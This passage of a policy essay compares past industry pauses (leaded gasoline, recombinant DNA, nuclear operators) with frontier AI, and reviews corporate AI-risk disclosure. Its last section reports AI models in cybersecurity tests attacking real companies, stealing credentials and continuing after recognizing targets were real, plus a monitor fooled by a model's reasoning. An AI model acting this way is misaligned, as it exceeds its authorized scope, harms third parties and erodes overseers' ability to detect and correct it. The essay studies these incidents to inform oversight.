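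The two companies had set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive. In 1925 the corporation withdrew leaded gasoline from the market until the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health officer, could hold a conference. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) lists Charles Kettering of General Motors as the first speaker after the government officials. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts that Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned the meeting that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that lead poisoning would take hold almost unnoticed. A committee of experts then studied the question for several months and found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926.

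The federal government first regulated lead in gasoline in January 1973, about 48 years after the pause. By then, American cars were releasing more than 270,000 tons of lead a year. Type Investigations (2000) cites a government estimate that lead-related heart disease had killed as many as 5,000 Americans annually. It dates the end of leaded gasoline for American cars to 1986, although a complete ban for road vehicles took effect only in 1996. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than 75 percent.

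The pause failed because its end depended on an inquiry too short to detect a slow poison. Once the committee had reported, managers could say that public authorities had examined the danger and allowed it. Industry then paid for most of the research on the subject for decades, and its representatives told the public there was no alternative. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who discovered the additive, insisted that only lead would work, a claim The Conversation calls false. Ethyl's managers had asked for official guidance, as Bennett recommends, but their industry supplied much of the information officials relied on.

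### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Biologists did better in 1974. Three years earlier, Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, even though nobody knew whether these experiments were dangerous. The letter covered, for example, experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

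As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. In February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for experiments that might be more dangerous. In June 1976, just under two years after the letter, the US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines for the research it funded. Congress considered several bills but passed none. Most of the feared hazards did not appear, and the agency began relaxing its guidelines within a few years.

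Restraint was fairly easy because the scientists worked in a small number of laboratories and depended on public grants. By pausing, they lost time and perhaps credit for a discovery, but seldom much money. These conditions were already changing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, and Genentech, the first major company to use it, opened in 1976. The federal guidelines did not bind private companies.

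The scientists had no more democratic mandate than Ethyl's managers. Journalists attended the Asilomar meeting, but the public had almost no part in it. The public had a larger part in the decision in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard. In 1976 the city council suspended the riskier experiments and asked a board of residents to study them. The board heard evidence for months and recommended allowing the work under rules somewhat stricter than the federal ones. The council adopted those rules in February 1977. This suggests that people outside the field can reach a sensible view of a technical risk when they have time and the experts have to answer their questions.

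### The nuclear operators' institute

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling water, but they discovered the problem in time. A few months later, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could be far more serious at full power. The warning did not reach the operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made that mistake in March 1979, and part of the reactor core melted.

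That December, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects plants, grades them and shares what one operator learns with the rest. Executives see how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already existed, added its own new safety rules in 1980.

The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj applies the same idea to AI companies and recommends the nuclear industry as their model.

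Fear of a shared disaster was probably not enough by itself. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting adequate changes. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the utility's top executives left the following year. The institute's criticism was much harder to ignore when a public agency could close a plant. Its members also had little to lose by sharing safety information, because most of them sold electricity in separate territories and did not compete for customers.

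### Strine's lessons and where the comparisons break down

Leo Strine is a former chief justice of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. His *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025) draws on the history of leaded gasoline, tobacco, asbestos and opioids to argue that society, not companies, must decide how far companies may use AI. Shareholders, he says, often recover their investment and more from companies that never pay for the damage they do. He therefore rejects the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has met its obligations to everyone else. He compares business to a badly refereed soccer match, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half.

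Strine would at first make companies strictly liable for harm caused by AI, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Companies might later earn a defense by showing with reliable evidence that their systems were safe. Not understanding how a system works would never be an excuse. If a subsidiary could not pay, liability would pass up to its owners and, as a last resort, to individual investors. This would make investors more cautious, though even they could not pay $10 trillion.

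Some of his advice needs no new law. A board could create a committee for the company's main danger instead of leaving it to the audit committee, which usually concentrates on finance. Directors could insist on seeing how the company's AI works, protect employees who raise concerns, and stop tying pay to sales alone. In the release case, a manager whose bonus depends on this year's profit loses money by building the safeguards, but her board could quickly change the terms of her bonus.

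Frontier AI differs from each of the historical cases in ways that affect how well restraint is likely to work.

| | Leaded gasoline | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held back | One company and its owners | University scientists | Electric utilities | A few AI companies |
| Cost of restraint to them | High | Low | Moderate | High |
| Competition | With other fuels | For scientific credit | Little | Intense |
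| Outside power to stop them | Some cities and states | Public funders | Federal regulator | European Commission |
| From first restraint to national rules | 48 years | 2 years, for publicly funded work | Rules already existed | No federal law yet in the United States |

Like Ethyl, AI companies could lose a lot by waiting. Like the biologists, they face a danger that nobody has measured well, and like the nuclear operators, they are few enough to watch one another. The DNA pause therefore gives some reason to think that experts can recognize a danger early, but not that companies would keep to a pause that cost them billions. The nuclear institute is a better model for sharing information about accidents than for delaying a profitable product.

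The timing of the harm also differs, because an AI catastrophe might come without earlier warning. Lead did enormous damage, but gradually, and people's exposure fell once governments acted. Three Mile Island frightened the nuclear industry into reform without killing anyone at the time.

Strine adds that no urgent problem requires the rapid and careless development of AI. This may be a little strong, since a patient who is dying now urgently needs any treatment AI might help find. But his point is about carelessness, and few of the patients who would benefit from an early release would miss out if a safer one came some months later.

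### What the largest companies acknowledge

Managers can hardly limit a risk they don't recognize. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined whether large companies publicly acknowledge 24 AI risks on which the same team had surveyed experts. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. They used a language model to help read 539 public documents, and people checked its classifications.

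Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62 percent. The top 100 most often acknowledged discrimination (41 percent), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35 percent). None of them mentioned companies or countries racing to build AI at the expense of safety, although experts had rated this among the most severe risks. Only four acknowledged that AI might develop dangerous capabilities.

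The 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100 acknowledged more risks than the other companies did. Eleven of them mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment, the risk that AI will act against its designers' or users' goals. Across all the companies, Saeri and colleagues found no sign that those the experts considered most responsible for a risk were more likely to acknowledge it.

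A company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, or publish a statement and do nothing. A food manufacturer has little reason to discuss AI that escapes human control. The sample also omits OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares when the team drew it in December 2025. The findings are therefore weak evidence of how frontier developers behave, but better evidence that regulators cannot learn about the gravest dangers from voluntary disclosures. Of the top 100 companies, 71 described some safety measure, but they rarely connected it to a particular risk.

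Saeri and colleagues recommend standard reporting requirements, citing a British rule that listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. Under the rule, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Emissions are much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe, so a reporting requirement for AI might achieve less.

### Anthropic's reports on its own test incidents

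Anthropic's disclosures in the summer of 2026 are a more direct test of self-reporting. The company began checking its own cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes what Anthropic found in 141,006 test runs.

In these tests, a model tries to break into simulated computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open, and three models attacked real organizations:

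- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as its fictional target, and carried on after recognizing that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 used the malicious package it had uploaded, which ran on 15 real systems, to steal credentials and enter a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

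The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the attacks. Without Anthropic's own search, the public might never have learned of them, and since nobody was hurt, the state AI laws probably did not require a report. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble and published its findings a week later. This is close to the best that self-reporting can do. But the earliest attack happened in April, and Anthropic looked for the attacks only after a competitor had disclosed something similar.

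Anthropic's first diagnosis was also too generous. In July, it judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after further experiments, it withdrew that judgment and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed this incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

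The first diagnosis favored Anthropic because it blamed a faulty test setup rather than the company's product. Anthropic says it made the error because it wanted to disclose quickly, which is believable, and it published the correction itself. Outside scrutiny seems to have helped. While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic found test runs that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It also agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to its records and staff.

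Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, which a public body found by testing a model itself. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection could not explain its actions. Anthropic did not withdraw its original diagnosis until September 9, almost six weeks after its first report. In that time, a developer that finishes a model every two months could have released the next one, believing that only the test setup needed fixing.
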